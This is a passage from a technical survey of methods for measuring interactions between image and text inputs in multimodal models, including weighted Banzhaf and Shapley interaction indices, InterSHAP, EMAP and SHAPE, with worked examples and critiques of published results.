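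Each token stays visible with probability p, independently of the others. The fitted term for a pair is its *weighted Banzhaf interaction*, the average second difference when every other token is visible with probability p. At p = 0.5, this is the ordinary Banzhaf index. A higher p gives more weight to lightly masked inputs, which look more like real pictures and captions.

Independent sampling also makes the method faster. FIxLIP draws m masked pictures and m masked captions, runs each through its encoder once, and compares every picture with every caption, which gives m² scores from 2m encodings. Shapley weights don't directly allow this shortcut, because they amount to drawing a new p for each context, so contexts with many patches also tend to have many words. The m² scores aren't independent, since each masked picture appears in m of them, and in the worst case they are only about as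 informative as m/2 independent scores. In practice, the shortcut made the model runs more than 20 times faster and the whole calculation about five times faster.

The number of pairs is still large. One version of CLIP divides a picture into 196 patches. With 30 text tokens, this makes 226 players and 25,425 pairs, of which 5,880 pair a patch with a text token. For large models, Baniecki and colleagues suggest keeping only the cross-modal pairs, or only the pairs among the most important tokens. The 72 most important tokens form 2,556 pairs.

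In a test on 1,000 captioned pictures, FIxLIP did better than *first-order* methods, which give each token one score and have no terms for pairs. Each method had to choose which tokens to keep to make the similarity as high or as low as possible. Setting p to 0.7 worked better when at least half of the input remained, and 0.3 worked better when less remained.

Another test joined four pictures into one and named up to four of the objects in the text. A method did well if its interactions were positive between a word and the matching picture and negative between the word and the other pictures:

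| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (first-order) | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (first-order) | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

First-order methods had little chance of succeeding with four objects, because a single map of the picture can't show which word each region belongs to. The test therefore shows that this task requires pair scores, but it provides little evidence that those scores are accurate. It also assumes that a good model lowers the similarity for every mismatched pair.

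Moeller and colleagues' method was the best at this test with four objects but did poorly at choosing which tokens to keep. Baniecki and colleagues attribute the poor result to the method leaving out the effects of single tokens and of pairs within a modality. Single tokens can have their own effects even though cosine similarity is a product, because a caption may be more similar to a blank picture than an empty caption is. These effects disappear only if the replacements for removed tokens have a similarity of about zero with everything.

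Pair scores can also reveal mistakes that a single number for the two modalities would not show. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, the strongest interaction linked the word "doll" in the caption to an image patch containing the word "dollar". The high similarity between the image and caption was correct, but it came partly from this mistaken match.

### Sampling error with many players

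*MultiSHAP* uses each set of four scores for one pair. Fumagalli and colleagues developed an estimator that uses every score for every pair, with a positive or negative weight that depends on which members of the pair were visible. Its estimates are correct on average, and their error shrinks as the sample grows. But they can be noisy because the estimator uses raw scores, which may be much larger than the second differences.

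Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) bound this noise in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. When the sampled sets are spread evenly over all sizes, the bound on the variance of a pair's estimate is proportional to the number of players divided by the number of sampled sets, so going from 20 players to 200 can take ten times as many runs for the same accuracy. For a single player's Shapley value, the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of players.

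ProxySHAP trains decision trees to predict the network's score from which players are visible. It can then calculate the trees' interactions exactly, without running the network again. It had the lowest errors in a comparison on 54 datasets. One explanation of SigLIP-2, a newer model similar to CLIP, took only 2,048 runs of the network.

Without correction, the results describe the trees, which may differ from the network. ProxySHAP can correct for this by estimating the interactions in the trees' prediction errors, but this uses the noisy estimator again. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 players. With more, it can add more error than it removes unless the sample is very large. An explanation with hundreds of patches may therefore have to rely on the trees alone.

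### Why the pairs don't add up to the whole

Even with no sampling error, the Shapley interaction indices between patches and words needn't add up to the interaction between the picture and the text. Suppose a model scores 1 if two particular patches and two particular words are all visible, and 0 otherwise. With whole modalities as players, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. With the two patches and two words as players, each pair has an index of 1/3, as in the earlier game that needs all four. Four of the six pairs link a patch to a word, so the cross-modal total is 4/3. The other two pairs each lie within one modality and also have an index of 1/3, although the score is 0 unless both modalities are present.

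The Harsanyi dividends explain the difference. The interaction between whole modalities is the sum of the dividends of every group that contains at least one patch and at least one word, each counted once. Since the Shapley interaction index gives each pair in a group of t players 1/(t − 1) of the group's dividend, the rs cross-modal pairs in a group of r patches and s words count its dividend

rs / (r + s − 1)

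times. This is exactly 1 if the group has only one patch or only one word, and more than 1 otherwise. The weighted Banzhaf index gives each pair p^(t − 2) of the dividend, so its total can be too high or too low:

| Group | Shapley | Banzhaf, p = 0.5 | Banzhaf, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 patch, 1 word | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 patch, 3 words | 1 | 0.75 | 1.47 |
| 2 patches, 2 words | 1.33 | 1 | 1.96 |
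| 5 patches, 5 words | 2.78 | 0.10 | 1.44 |
| 10 patches, 10 words | 5.26 | 0.0004 | 0.16 |

An object usually covers several patches, and a phrase several words, so larger groups are likely to matter. If a network needs ten patches and ten words together, the ordinary Banzhaf index of any pair in the group almost misses the interaction, because it averages over random subsets of the other players, which rarely include all 18 remaining members. Dividends of opposite sign can cancel in the interaction between whole modalities without cancelling in the sum over patch-word pairs. If a group of two patches and two words has a dividend of 1, and one patch-word pair within it has a dividend of −1, the whole-modality interaction is 0, but the cross-modal Shapley indices sum to 1/3.

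The efficient indices don't solve this, because they fix only the total of all the scores. In the game that needs two patches and two words, the cross-modal pairs sum to 4/3 with n-Shapley values, 2/3 with Shapley-Taylor and 6/5 with Faith-Shap.

Moeller and colleagues do get pair scores that add up, by dividing the whole-modality interaction among pairs of patches and words. They follow a straight line from a black picture to the real one, and from a caption of padding tokens to the real caption, and use derivatives to work out how much each patch changes the picture's embedding and each word the caption's. The score for a pair is the product of the two changes, summed over the entries of the embeddings. The patches' changes add up to the total change in the picture's embedding, and likewise for the words, so apart from numerical error the pair scores add up to the interaction between picture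 and caption. The method requires access to the network's derivatives and two encoders whose outputs are combined only in a final dot product, so it wouldn't work for ViLT.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) combines the two levels for models that generate text from a picture and a prompt. It first scores individual tokens, then hides the whole picture, the whole prompt or both, and records how much the log-probability of the generated text falls. From these drops it computes Shapley values for the picture and the prompt as two players, and it rescales the picture's token scores so that the picture and prompt totals have the same ratio as their Shapley values. This corrects the balance between the modalities but does not show whether they interact, because two-player Shapley values split any interaction evenly.

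## How InterSHAP turns interactions into one percentage

Scores for pairs of patches and words show where a network combines its inputs, but researchers comparing whole networks usually want one number, so Wenderoth and colleagues designed InterSHAP. It treats each modality as one player, requires no labels, and expresses interactions as a percentage of everything the modalities contribute to the network's output.

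### The calculation

InterSHAP has four steps:

1. Take a sample. For each set of modalities, keep those modalities and replace the others with the ones from a random training sample. Record the probability of the predicted class, repeat with other training samples, and average.
2. Compute each modality's Shapley value and each pair's halved interaction index, φᵢⱼ. Subtract a modality's halved interactions from its Shapley value to get its main effect, φᵢᵢ.
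3. Put these numbers in a square table, average each entry over all N samples, and then drop its sign: Φᵢⱼ = |(1/N) Σ φᵢⱼ|.
4. Divide the sum of the off-diagonal entries, which are the interactions, by the sum of all the entries, which the paper calls the model's behaviour.

Each pair's two halves add up to the full interaction, as in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). For the slide and gene profile with scores of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.05, the main effects are 0.4 and 0.6 and the interaction is 0.05, so

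InterSHAP = 0.05 / (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.05) = 4.8%.

If the score with both modalities were 0.95 instead of 1.05, the interaction would be −0.05 and InterSHAP would still be 4.8%. A network that gains from the combination and a network whose modalities overlap can therefore get the same percentage. *MultiSHAP* avoids this by keeping the signs in its synergy ratio. Signs would not settle everything, because a negative interaction can mean that one input cancels the other, the objection raised in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*

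InterSHAP is also a ratio, so it can rise when the main effects shrink and the interactions stay the same. With main effects of 0.2 and 0.3, the same interaction of 0.05 gives 9.1%. *REPID* (2022) describes this behaviour in the H-statistic, another normalised measure of interaction. In its example, one feature's H-statistic rose when that feature's main effect fell from 1 to 0.1.

### Averaging first or dropping the sign first

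Step 3 averages over the samples before taking absolute values. Suppose there are two samples, and only the first modality has a main effect, 0.3 in one sample and 0.9 in the other. The interactions, +0.1 and −0.1, average to zero, so the dataset's score is 0%, even though both predictions depend on an interaction.

Wenderoth and colleagues also define a local version, which drops the signs within each sample. It gives 0.1/0.4 = 25% for one sample and 0.1/1.0 = 10% for the other, an average of 17.5%. They recommend the global version for describing a dataset and the local one for explaining a single prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis.

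InterSHAP averages first so that opposing effects cancel instead of inflating the score. This removes noise, such as the small interactions of either sign that random replacements can give an additive function. But it removes real interactions just as readily if they are positive for some samples and negative for others.

How much the interactions cancel when averaged across samples depends on which output is scored. In XOR data with random replacements, the interaction in the probability of "different" is +½ for half the samples and −½ for the rest, so the average is zero. Scoring the probability of the predicted class avoids this cancellation. Having both bits present raises the probability of whichever class is correct, so the interaction is always +½.

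Main effects can cancel too, which can make the global score far too high. For example, the model F = x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂ is nearly additive. Suppose both inputs are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If the replacement is the average input, the main effects are x₁ and x₂, which average to zero, while the interaction, 0.1x₁x₂, averages 0.08. Global InterSHAP therefore approaches 100% as the sample grows. Averaging absolute values instead gives about 5%, which describes the model much better.

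This makes the global version risky for a regression output, a log-risk, or the probability of one fixed class. Swift and colleagues, who score a log-risk, take absolute values for each patient before summing. They still call the result global InterSHAP and write that negative values indicate redundancy, but their formula can't produce negative values because it contains only absolute values.

### Tests on planted data

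To check the score, Wenderoth and colleagues generated data in which they controlled where the information was. For each of 20,000 samples they drew two random bits and used their XOR as the label. They turned each bit into a list of random numbers centred on −0.35 for a 0 and 0.35 for a 1, then passed the lists through a random matrix to produce modalities of 110 and 90 features.

They made four versions of the data:

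- **Synergy:** each modality holds one of the bits.
- **Uniqueness:** one modality holds both bits, and the other holds only noise.
- **Redundancy:** both modalities hold both bits.
- **Random:** both modalities are noise, and the labels are random.

In the uniqueness data, the label is still an XOR, so a network needs strong interactions to predict it, but those interactions are all within one modality. This makes the data a good test, because a score that only detected a complicated network would be wrongly high.

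Wenderoth and colleagues first applied InterSHAP to the XOR function itself, where they knew the right answer. They then trained small fully connected networks that received both modalities at the input (early fusion):

| Data | XOR function | Network, global | Network, average of local scores | Network's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | 99.7% | 98.0% | 85.8% | 92.4 |
| Uniqueness | 0% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 99.5 |
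| Redundancy | not applicable | 38.6% | 37.3% | 97.4 |
| Random labels | not applicable | 57.8% | 40.0% | 50.0 |

The synergy and uniqueness results are what a good measure should give. The local scores are further from 100% and 0%, and they vary a lot between samples, with a standard deviation of 12 points on the synergy data and 25 on the redundancy data. The XOR function itself had a local average of 96.9% on the synergy data, so masking error explains only a small part of why the network scored 85.8% rather than 100%.

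A second set of tests, in which the label is 1 if a sum of features exceeds 0.5, is harder to interpret. When all those features came from one modality, InterSHAP was 2.6% or 2.3%, depending on the modality. When they came from both, it was 15.1%, and two mixed versions gave 9.7% and 7.1%. Wenderoth and colleagues call the 15.1% case synergy and take the ordering as evidence that InterSHAP measures the degree of synergy.

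But a cut-off on a sum is an additive rule. A network can follow it by adding a contribution from each modality, so this is a case of complementarity. F1 rose from about 79 with one modality to 87.6 with both, as can happen when additive sources are combined. The measured interactions may come from computing InterSHAP on probabilities. On that scale, the earlier additive model with a starting logit of 0 and steps of 2 has an InterSHAP of 27%.

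### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Wenderoth and colleagues then changed the layer where the network joins its modalities. Each cell gives InterSHAP, followed by F1:

| Fusion | Synergy data | Uniqueness data | Redundancy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 98.0%, F1 92.4 | 0.2%, F1 99.5 | 38.6%, F1 97.4 |
| Intermediate | 94.8%, F1 80.0 | 0.6%, F1 96.0 | 47.2%, F1 92.4 |
| Late | 0.5%, F1 49.7 | 0.5%, F1 60.5 | 1.1%, F1 57.8 |

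The late-fusion network joins the modalities just before its output layer, which can only add their contributions to the logits. It therefore can't learn XOR across modalities. Its F1 of 49.7 is what guessing would give, and its InterSHAP of 0.5% correctly shows almost no interaction.

The late-fusion network's other results suggest that it had another problem. On the uniqueness data it reached only 60.5, even though one of its branches receives all the information needed and a network trained on that modality alone reached 99.5. An inability to combine modalities can't explain that failure, so these networks are a poor guide to how well late fusion works in general.

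A low InterSHAP score doesn't by itself show whether a model lacks interactions it needs. The early-fusion network scores below 1% on the uniqueness data, where it solves the task almost perfectly without interactions. The late-fusion network also scores below 1% on the synergy data, but there the task requires interactions and the network has none.

### High scores without useful synergy

On the redundancy data, either modality alone is enough for accurate prediction. Networks trained on a single modality reached F1 scores of 96.7 and 91.4, and the network trained on both reached 97.4. Adding the second modality improved on the better single-modality score by at most 0.7 points, yet InterSHAP attributed 38.6% of the network's behaviour to interactions.

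The charts of average contributions make this more surprising because they show a positive interaction, where one would expect redundancy to produce a negative one. The probability of the predicted class starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.983. The first modality adds 0.27, the second 0.03, and the interaction 0.19.

The masking probably explains this. Replacing one modality creates pairs whose bits disagree, and the training data contained no such pairs. If they lower the network's confidence, each modality looks weak when the other is replaced, and the interaction looks positive. Keeping the sign would not have helped here. The network may well compute such an interaction, but it is hardly necessary on real data.

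The random labels are a more extreme case, because nothing in the inputs predicts them. The network's F1 was 50.0, no better than guessing, yet its average confidence was about 80% and InterSHAP was 57.8%. Wenderoth and colleagues trained it for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) without stopping early, so it had probably memorised training examples using features of both modalities. Those interactions are real properties of the network, but they don't help it predict new labels.

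A high score can therefore come from a pattern that the task requires, from the network's reaction to mismatched inputs, or from memorised noise, so it is not evidence of useful synergy. For the random labels, EMAP, which the next section explains, measured almost no effect of interactions on F1 because there was no performance to lose.

Wenderoth and colleagues regard this independence from performance as an advantage, though they accept that others may disagree. They argue mainly that an explanation should cover the prediction a model made, even if it was wrong. A score based on accuracy could miss an interaction that led a network to the wrong diagnosis. A score that doesn't need labels also works on patients whose outcomes nobody knows yet, and it can reveal interactions that barely affect the overall F1 because they matter only for a rare class.

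These are good reasons to use InterSHAP for debugging. But finding out whether a network has learned something valuable from combining modalities also requires the labels, for example to check whether accuracy falls when the interactions are removed.

### What a rise in the score can mean

Researchers have started using InterSHAP to show that a training method encourages synergy. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), by Wen, Zheng and colleagues, compares networks trained with and without a term meant to encourage synergy. Over 15 random seeds, the term raised InterSHAP from 5.78% to 7.32% on a humour dataset and from 1.34% to 2.54% on hospital records. The paper calls this "strong empirical evidence" that the term encourages richer interactions.

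The rises were statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to the choice of random seeds. But they could still reflect interactions that are negative or not useful, or main effects that shrank. Accuracy on the humour data is better evidence that the term helped, since it rose from 63.8% to 65.4% when the term was added to the other training terms.

The same paper found that small test sets make InterSHAP unreliable. It could compare the methods on test sets of 1,058 and 3,262 samples, but the results on sets of 686 and 138 were too noisy to compare. *InfMasking* (2026) also reports a large spread over eight runs. On a dataset of hateful content, its training method raised the average InterSHAP from 0.25% to 8.91%, but the standard deviation of the higher figure was 6.10 points. *InfMasking* uses the score to describe the trained predictor and estimates synergistic information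 about the label separately.

*MSCR* shows why an InterSHAP percentage has to be reported with the model output it was computed on. Its training method roughly doubled InterSHAP on two audio-visual datasets, from 5.2% to 10.3% and from 4.7% to 9.2%, and raised it from 12.1% to 18.2% on a third. But the paper's default fusion adds one linear function of each modality's encoding, which makes the logits exactly additive. The scores appear to come from this fusion, and if so, InterSHAP computed on the logits should be 0% in every case. Computing it on probabilities would explain the nonzero scores, but the paper doesn't specify which output it used.

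*MSCR*'s training also penalises the network when shuffling one modality between samples changes its prediction a lot. This penalty could shrink the main effects and so raise InterSHAP even if the interactions don't grow. Reporting the average main effects and interactions beside the percentage would show which had changed.

### Different denominators

Swift and colleagues print a formula that differs from the original in two ways. It counts the halved interaction once instead of twice, and its denominator contains the Shapley values, which already include half the interaction each, instead of the main effects. The table applies three versions to the slide and gene profile, and to XOR with random replacements, where the scores are ½, ½, ½ and 1:

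| Formula | Slide and gene profile | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| InterSHAP | 0.05 / (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.05) = 4.8% | 0.5 / (0 + 0 + 0.5) = 100% |
| As Swift and colleagues print it | 0.025 / (0.425 + 0.625 + 0.025) = 2.3% | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 33% |
| Main effects, with the halved interaction counted once | 0.025 / (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.025) = 2.4% | 0.25 / (0 + 0 + 0.25) = 100% |

Their worked example gives 2.4% because it uses 0.6 instead of 0.625 for the gene profile. The choice of formula matters much more, since one formula gives half the score of the other for the same network.

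The problem is clearest with XOR. With averaged replacements, neither bit has a main effect, so the whole effect is interaction. The printed formula divides it among three equal terms and gives one third. It also gives one third with a fixed baseline of (0, 0), taken over the four possible inputs. Yet Swift and colleagues report 99.7% in their XOR test. The printed formula can't produce that figure with averaged replacements, but either of the versions that use main effects could. Their results may therefore come from a different calculation than the one in the paper.

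Their other checks don't show which formula they used. A sum of two separate risk scores has no interaction, and its InterSHAP was below 10⁻¹⁵, but every formula in the table gives zero in that case.

The uncertainty affects how to read their glioma percentages, which range from 3.0% to 4.8%. If they counted the halved interaction once, with either denominator, the original formula would give the same networks roughly 6% to 10%, assuming the main effects and interactions are all positive. If they used the original formula, no correction is needed. The interactions are small in either case, but the figures can't safely be compared with InterSHAP scores from other papers.

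### More than two modalities

With three or more modalities, InterSHAP has a problem even when every score is exact. Suppose the score rises by 1 only when all n modalities are present. This is a pure n-way interaction, so the interaction percentage should be 100%.

The Shapley value splits the 1 equally, and each modality gets 1/n, the share that *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) derives for an interaction among n features. The interaction index of each pair is 1/(n − 1), so each off-diagonal entry is half of that. There are n(n − 1) such entries, and they sum to

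n(n − 1) × 1 / (2(n − 1)) = n/2.

A modality's main effect is its Shapley value minus its n − 1 halved interactions:

1/n − (n − 1) / (2(n − 1)) = 1/n − ½.

This is zero for two modalities and negative for more. The negative main effects correct for the overcounting in the pairs, so that everything still adds up to 1. But InterSHAP drops their signs, which turns the correction into an extra contribution of (n − 2)/2 to the denominator. The score is then

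(n/2) / (n/2 + (n − 2)/2) = n / (2(n − 1)).

A pure interaction scores 100% if it needs two modalities, 75% if it needs three and 67% if it needs four, and the score approaches 50% as the number grows.

Wenderoth and colleagues found that the trained network's InterSHAP on their synergy data fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four. They suggest two reasons. The first is that their data contain less synergy when there are more modalities, because the label is 1 only if exactly one bit is 1. A 1 in any two modalities is enough to determine that the label is 0, whatever the others contain. The second is that the networks learned the task less well, with an F1 of 79.2 for three modalities and 76.4 for four. They add that they can't rule out that InterSHAP itself contributed to the fall.

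The label is 1 only if exactly one bit is 1. The paper's text and reference function use this rule, but its pseudocode uses the formula for *parity*, the usual extension of XOR, where the label is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. The two rules agree for two bits but not for three 1s, which parity labels 1 and the exactly-one rule labels 0. The difference matters because parity is a pure n-way interaction, so the limits of 75% and 67% apply to a network that computes it perfectly.

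For a perfect network on the exactly-one rule, the score can be worked out in the same way. With three modalities and random replacements, the probability of the correct label averages 0.531 with no modality present, 0.563 with one, 0.625 with two and 1 with all three. The second difference for a pair is 0.031 without the third modality and 0.313 with it, so the index is 0.172. Each main effect is −0.016. The interactions of the three pairs sum to 0.516, and InterSHAP is

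0.516 / (0.516 + 0.047) = 91.7%.

The same calculation for four modalities gives 87.5%:

| Modalities | Perfect network, parity | Perfect network, exactly one 1 | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 75% | 91.7% | 88.8% |
| 4 | 67% | 87.5% | 64.1% |

With three modalities, the trained network is only three points below a perfect one, so the label rule and the way InterSHAP counts interactions account for most of the fall. With four, it is 23 points below, most likely because it didn't fully learn the label rule, although we can't tell from its F1 of 76.4 what it learned instead.

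Wenderoth and colleagues propose trying Faith-Shap or the Shapley-Taylor index in place of the Shapley interaction index. For a pure interaction, Shapley-Taylor would solve the problem because it assigns zero to single players, so the score is 100% for any number of modalities. Faith-Shap would hardly help. Like the Shapley interaction index, it assigns negative values to single players, and the score would be 75% for three modalities and 69% for four.

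InterSHAP can also be zero because interactions in different contexts cancel out. In the majority-voting game, the interaction index is zero for every pair, so InterSHAP would be 0% even though no player earns anything alone. With three or more modalities, a score of zero therefore doesn't establish that there are no interactions, although Wenderoth and colleagues write that InterSHAP can "conclusively identify the absence of interactions".

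## Removing interactions from a trained model to see what they contribute

InterSHAP measures how much of a network's output comes from interactions, but not whether they improve its predictions. An older method, *empirical multimodally-additive projection* (EMAP; Hessel and Lee, 2020), tests this by replacing a trained model's predictions with the closest additive ones and comparing the accuracy before and after. If accuracy barely changes, the interactions contributed little to the model's accuracy on that data.

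### The calculation

EMAP needs a trained model and N labelled pairs of texts and images, usually from the test set:

1. Run the model on every text with every image, including mismatched pairs, and put the N² logits in a table.
2. Average each row, each column and the whole table.
3. For each real pair, add its row average to its column average and subtract the overall average.
4. Compare the accuracy of these new logits with that of the original ones.

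With several classes, each class gets its own table. Hessel and Lee give a small example for one class, with the real pairs on the diagonal:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Column average | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The first pair's new logit is −0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.8, and the other two are 2.1 and 0.5. The original logits were −1.3, 3.0 and 0.7, so the interactions contributed −0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. No logit changes sign, so all three predictions stay the same.

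Step 3 subtracts the overall average because the row and column averages both include it. The algorithm and worked example in Hessel and Lee's paper do this, but one of the paper's equations has a plus sign instead, even in the published version. A plus would raise every new logit in the example by 1.2 and turn the first prediction from negative to positive.

### Why this is the closest additive fit

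Let rᵢⱼ be the difference between the model's logit for text i with image j and the EMAP value for that cell. These differences sum to zero along every row and every column. Any other additive table differs from EMAP's by some gᵢ + hⱼ, so its squared error is

Σ (rᵢⱼ − gᵢ − hⱼ)² = Σ rᵢⱼ² + Σ (gᵢ + hⱼ)².

The cross terms vanish because each gᵢ multiplies a row sum of zero and each hⱼ multiplies a column sum of zero. Moving away from EMAP can therefore only increase the error. Hessel and Lee reach the same result by showing that the error is convex and that a unique set of predictions minimizes it.

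EMAP fits its additive model to all N² combinations of text and image. If it used only the real pairs and each text occurred once, the additive model could match the network exactly by assigning each text its pair's logit and each image zero, even if the network relied on interactions. Including the mismatched pairs prevents this, but it also introduces off-manifold inputs, which are a problem for marginal masking too.

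### The same second difference

A row average is the model's average score when the text is present and the image comes from the other samples, which is v(text) under marginal masking. A column average is v(image) in the same way. For a real pair,

F − EMAP = v(both) − v(text) − v(image) + v(neither).

This is the two-player second difference, which is also the interaction term in the marginal version of functional ANOVA.

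Only the calculation of v(neither) can vary. EMAP averages all N² cells, which gives 0.6 in the example. If both replacements come from the same sample, v(neither) is the average over the real pairs, 0.8, and each second difference rises by 0.2. For an additive model the two averages are equal, so its second differences stay at zero. For other models with a fixed output, taking both replacements from the same sample doubles the average second difference over the dataset, here from 0.2 to 0.4. Global InterSHAP uses that average, so the choice can change its percentage.

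InterSHAP and EMAP therefore both start from the interaction part of a model's prediction. InterSHAP compares its size with that of the main effects, while EMAP subtracts it from each prediction and compares the result with the labels.

### What happened without the interactions

Hessel and Lee first tried EMAP on tasks that need interactions. In one synthetic task, the label depended on whether two random vectors, one per modality, pointed in broadly the same direction. A neural network got 99.0% right, and its EMAP got 53.8%, close to guessing. A linear model, which is already additive, got 52.8% with and without EMAP.

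They then tested LXMERT, a pretrained Transformer that processes pictures and text together, on two sets of questions about pictures. Removing interactions lowered its accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. The reduced scores were still well above the 23.4% and 18.1% that come from always giving the most common answer, and were roughly what a text-only network can achieve.

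The other seven tasks came from social media, and nobody had balanced them to require both modalities. The scores are AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one), F1 or accuracy:

| Task | Linear model | Best interactive model | Its EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: author's intent (AUC) | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram: semiotic relation (AUC) | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
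| Instagram: contextual relation (AUC) | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter: what the image adds to the text (F1) | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit: which post is more popular (accuracy) | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter: sentiment, first dataset (AUC) | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter: sentiment, second dataset (accuracy) | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

On six of the seven tasks, removing the interactions barely changed performance. In the last row, the interactive model beat the linear one by 4.8 points, and its EMAP kept 4.6 of them, so nearly all of the gain must have come from handling each modality more flexibly. This is why comparing two models is weak evidence of interactions.

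The exception was the Twitter task about what the image adds, where EMAP lowered the score by 2.4 points and changed 14.5% of the predictions. Retraining the same model with a different random seed changed 24.5% of the predictions but lowered the score by only 0.2 points. The number of changed predictions is therefore a poor measure of how much the interactions contribute to performance.

Hessel and Lee warn against concluding that these tasks are additive, since EMAP describes one trained model on one dataset. They offer three possible explanations. First, the tasks may not require complex reasoning across modalities, although if people outperform the models on a task, this wouldn't explain why. Second, interactions may take a lot of data to learn. That is plausible for the Instagram tasks, with about 1,300 posts, but the Reddit task had 87,200 pairs, and removing interactions there also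 barely reduced performance. Third, the models may have been too weak within each modality, since a network that can't recognise what is in a picture can hardly learn how it relates to the caption. All of these models date from 2020 or earlier, so if the third explanation is right, newer ones might learn more interactions.

### Additive scores and additive decisions

EMAP measures accuracy, which depends only on decisions, and an additive score can reproduce the decisions of a model that isn't additive. For example, a model might predict the logical AND of two bits, a and b, with a logit of 1 if both are 1 and −1 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), the second difference at (1, 1) is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the model isn't additive. If all four combinations are equally common, EMAP replaces the logit with a + b − 1.5, which is 0.5 at (1, 1) and negative elsewhere, so accuracy stays at 100%.

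Hessel and Lee note that additive models can fit all 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits except XOR and its negation. This holds when a cut-off turns the model's sum into an answer. If the sum has to equal the function's value, additive models can fit only six: the two constants, the two bits and their negations. The other eight functions they can fit with a cut-off, including AND and OR, need an interaction to produce the exact values but not to produce the right decisions.

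EMAP can also lose accuracy when an additive rule would be perfect, because it minimises squared error rather than the number of mistakes. Suppose each bit in the AND example is 1 in only 20% of samples, independently of the other. EMAP's logit at (1, 1) is then −0.28, so it misclassifies every positive case and accuracy falls to 96%. The additive rule a + b − 1.5 still makes no mistakes. A fall in accuracy under EMAP therefore shows that the model's decisions depend on its interactions, but a different model might be as accurate without them.

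Additive decisions soon become inadequate as functions get more complicated. Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random logical circuits with three bits per modality, and additive models fitted none of them perfectly.

### Swapping inputs in newer models

EMAP requires 250,000 runs of the model for 500 samples. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) used a related method that takes less compute on 23 benchmarks of questions about pictures. They replaced the picture, the question or both with those of random samples and measured accuracy each time, mostly using the majority vote of three models with up to 34 billion parameters. The models needed both inputs to do much better than chance on only four benchmarks. They beat chance by 26 points on GQA with the right question and a random picture, and by 41 points on MMBench with the right picture and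 a random question. Comparisons that included the newer Qwen3-VL showed similar biases on selected benchmarks.

These figures show that one input is often enough for a good guess, but not whether the model adds the two inputs' evidence or combines it in another way. Two noisy sensors would also beat chance separately and do better together. EMAP can distinguish these cases because it adds the separate contributions before measuring accuracy. The picture-only figure may also include interaction between image and text. The multiple-choice options must have stayed in place for the original answer to count as correct, so a model could still match the picture with the words in the options.

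Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, tested current models that process both images and sound. They took two music clips with different answers to the same question, such as whether there is a cello sound, and scored all four combinations of image and sound by the difference in log-probability between the two answers. These scores form the EMAP table for N = 2, and the paper's interaction term is exactly twice the gap between a matched pair's score and its EMAP.

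The main result is that, on questions about sound, the image accounted for about half of the combined main effects of image and sound in both model families tested, although it should have had no effect. Training on swapped clips, with the sound determining the correct answer, reduced the image's share by 59.9%. This share leaves out the interaction between image and sound, so a share of zero wouldn't prove that a model ignores the image. For example, if changing the image raises the score by 2 with one sound and lowers it by 2 with the other, the image's average effect is zero.

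*Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) adapts a method that exam designers use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together. It splits the ability of each of 24 vision-language models, and the difficulty of each question, into image-only, text-only and cross-modal parts. The model rankings stayed reliable even when half of the questions were artificial low-quality ones. Like EMAP, the method measures task success rather than how a network computes its score.

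### Shapley scores for accuracy

Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, apply the Shapley formulas to accuracy itself. They define v(S) as the model's accuracy over a dataset when zeros replace the absent modality. If both modalities are absent, v(S) is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. Their *cooperation score* is the second difference of the four accuracies.

They tested it on tweets with images (B-T4SA), spoken opinions with transcripts (CMU-MOSEI), and pairs of sentences (SNLI). In SNLI, the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and each sentence counts as a modality. Accuracies are in percent, and the cooperation scores appear to be percentages of each network's own accuracy, although the paper's formula leaves out that division:

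| Dataset | Best single modality | Early fusion | Cooperation | Late fusion | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-T4SA | 94.9 | 95.0 | 1.0 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 80.2 | 80.2 | 0.0 | 80.7 | 0.1 |
| SNLI | 66.3 | 82.5 | 42.5 | 69.8 | 10.6 |

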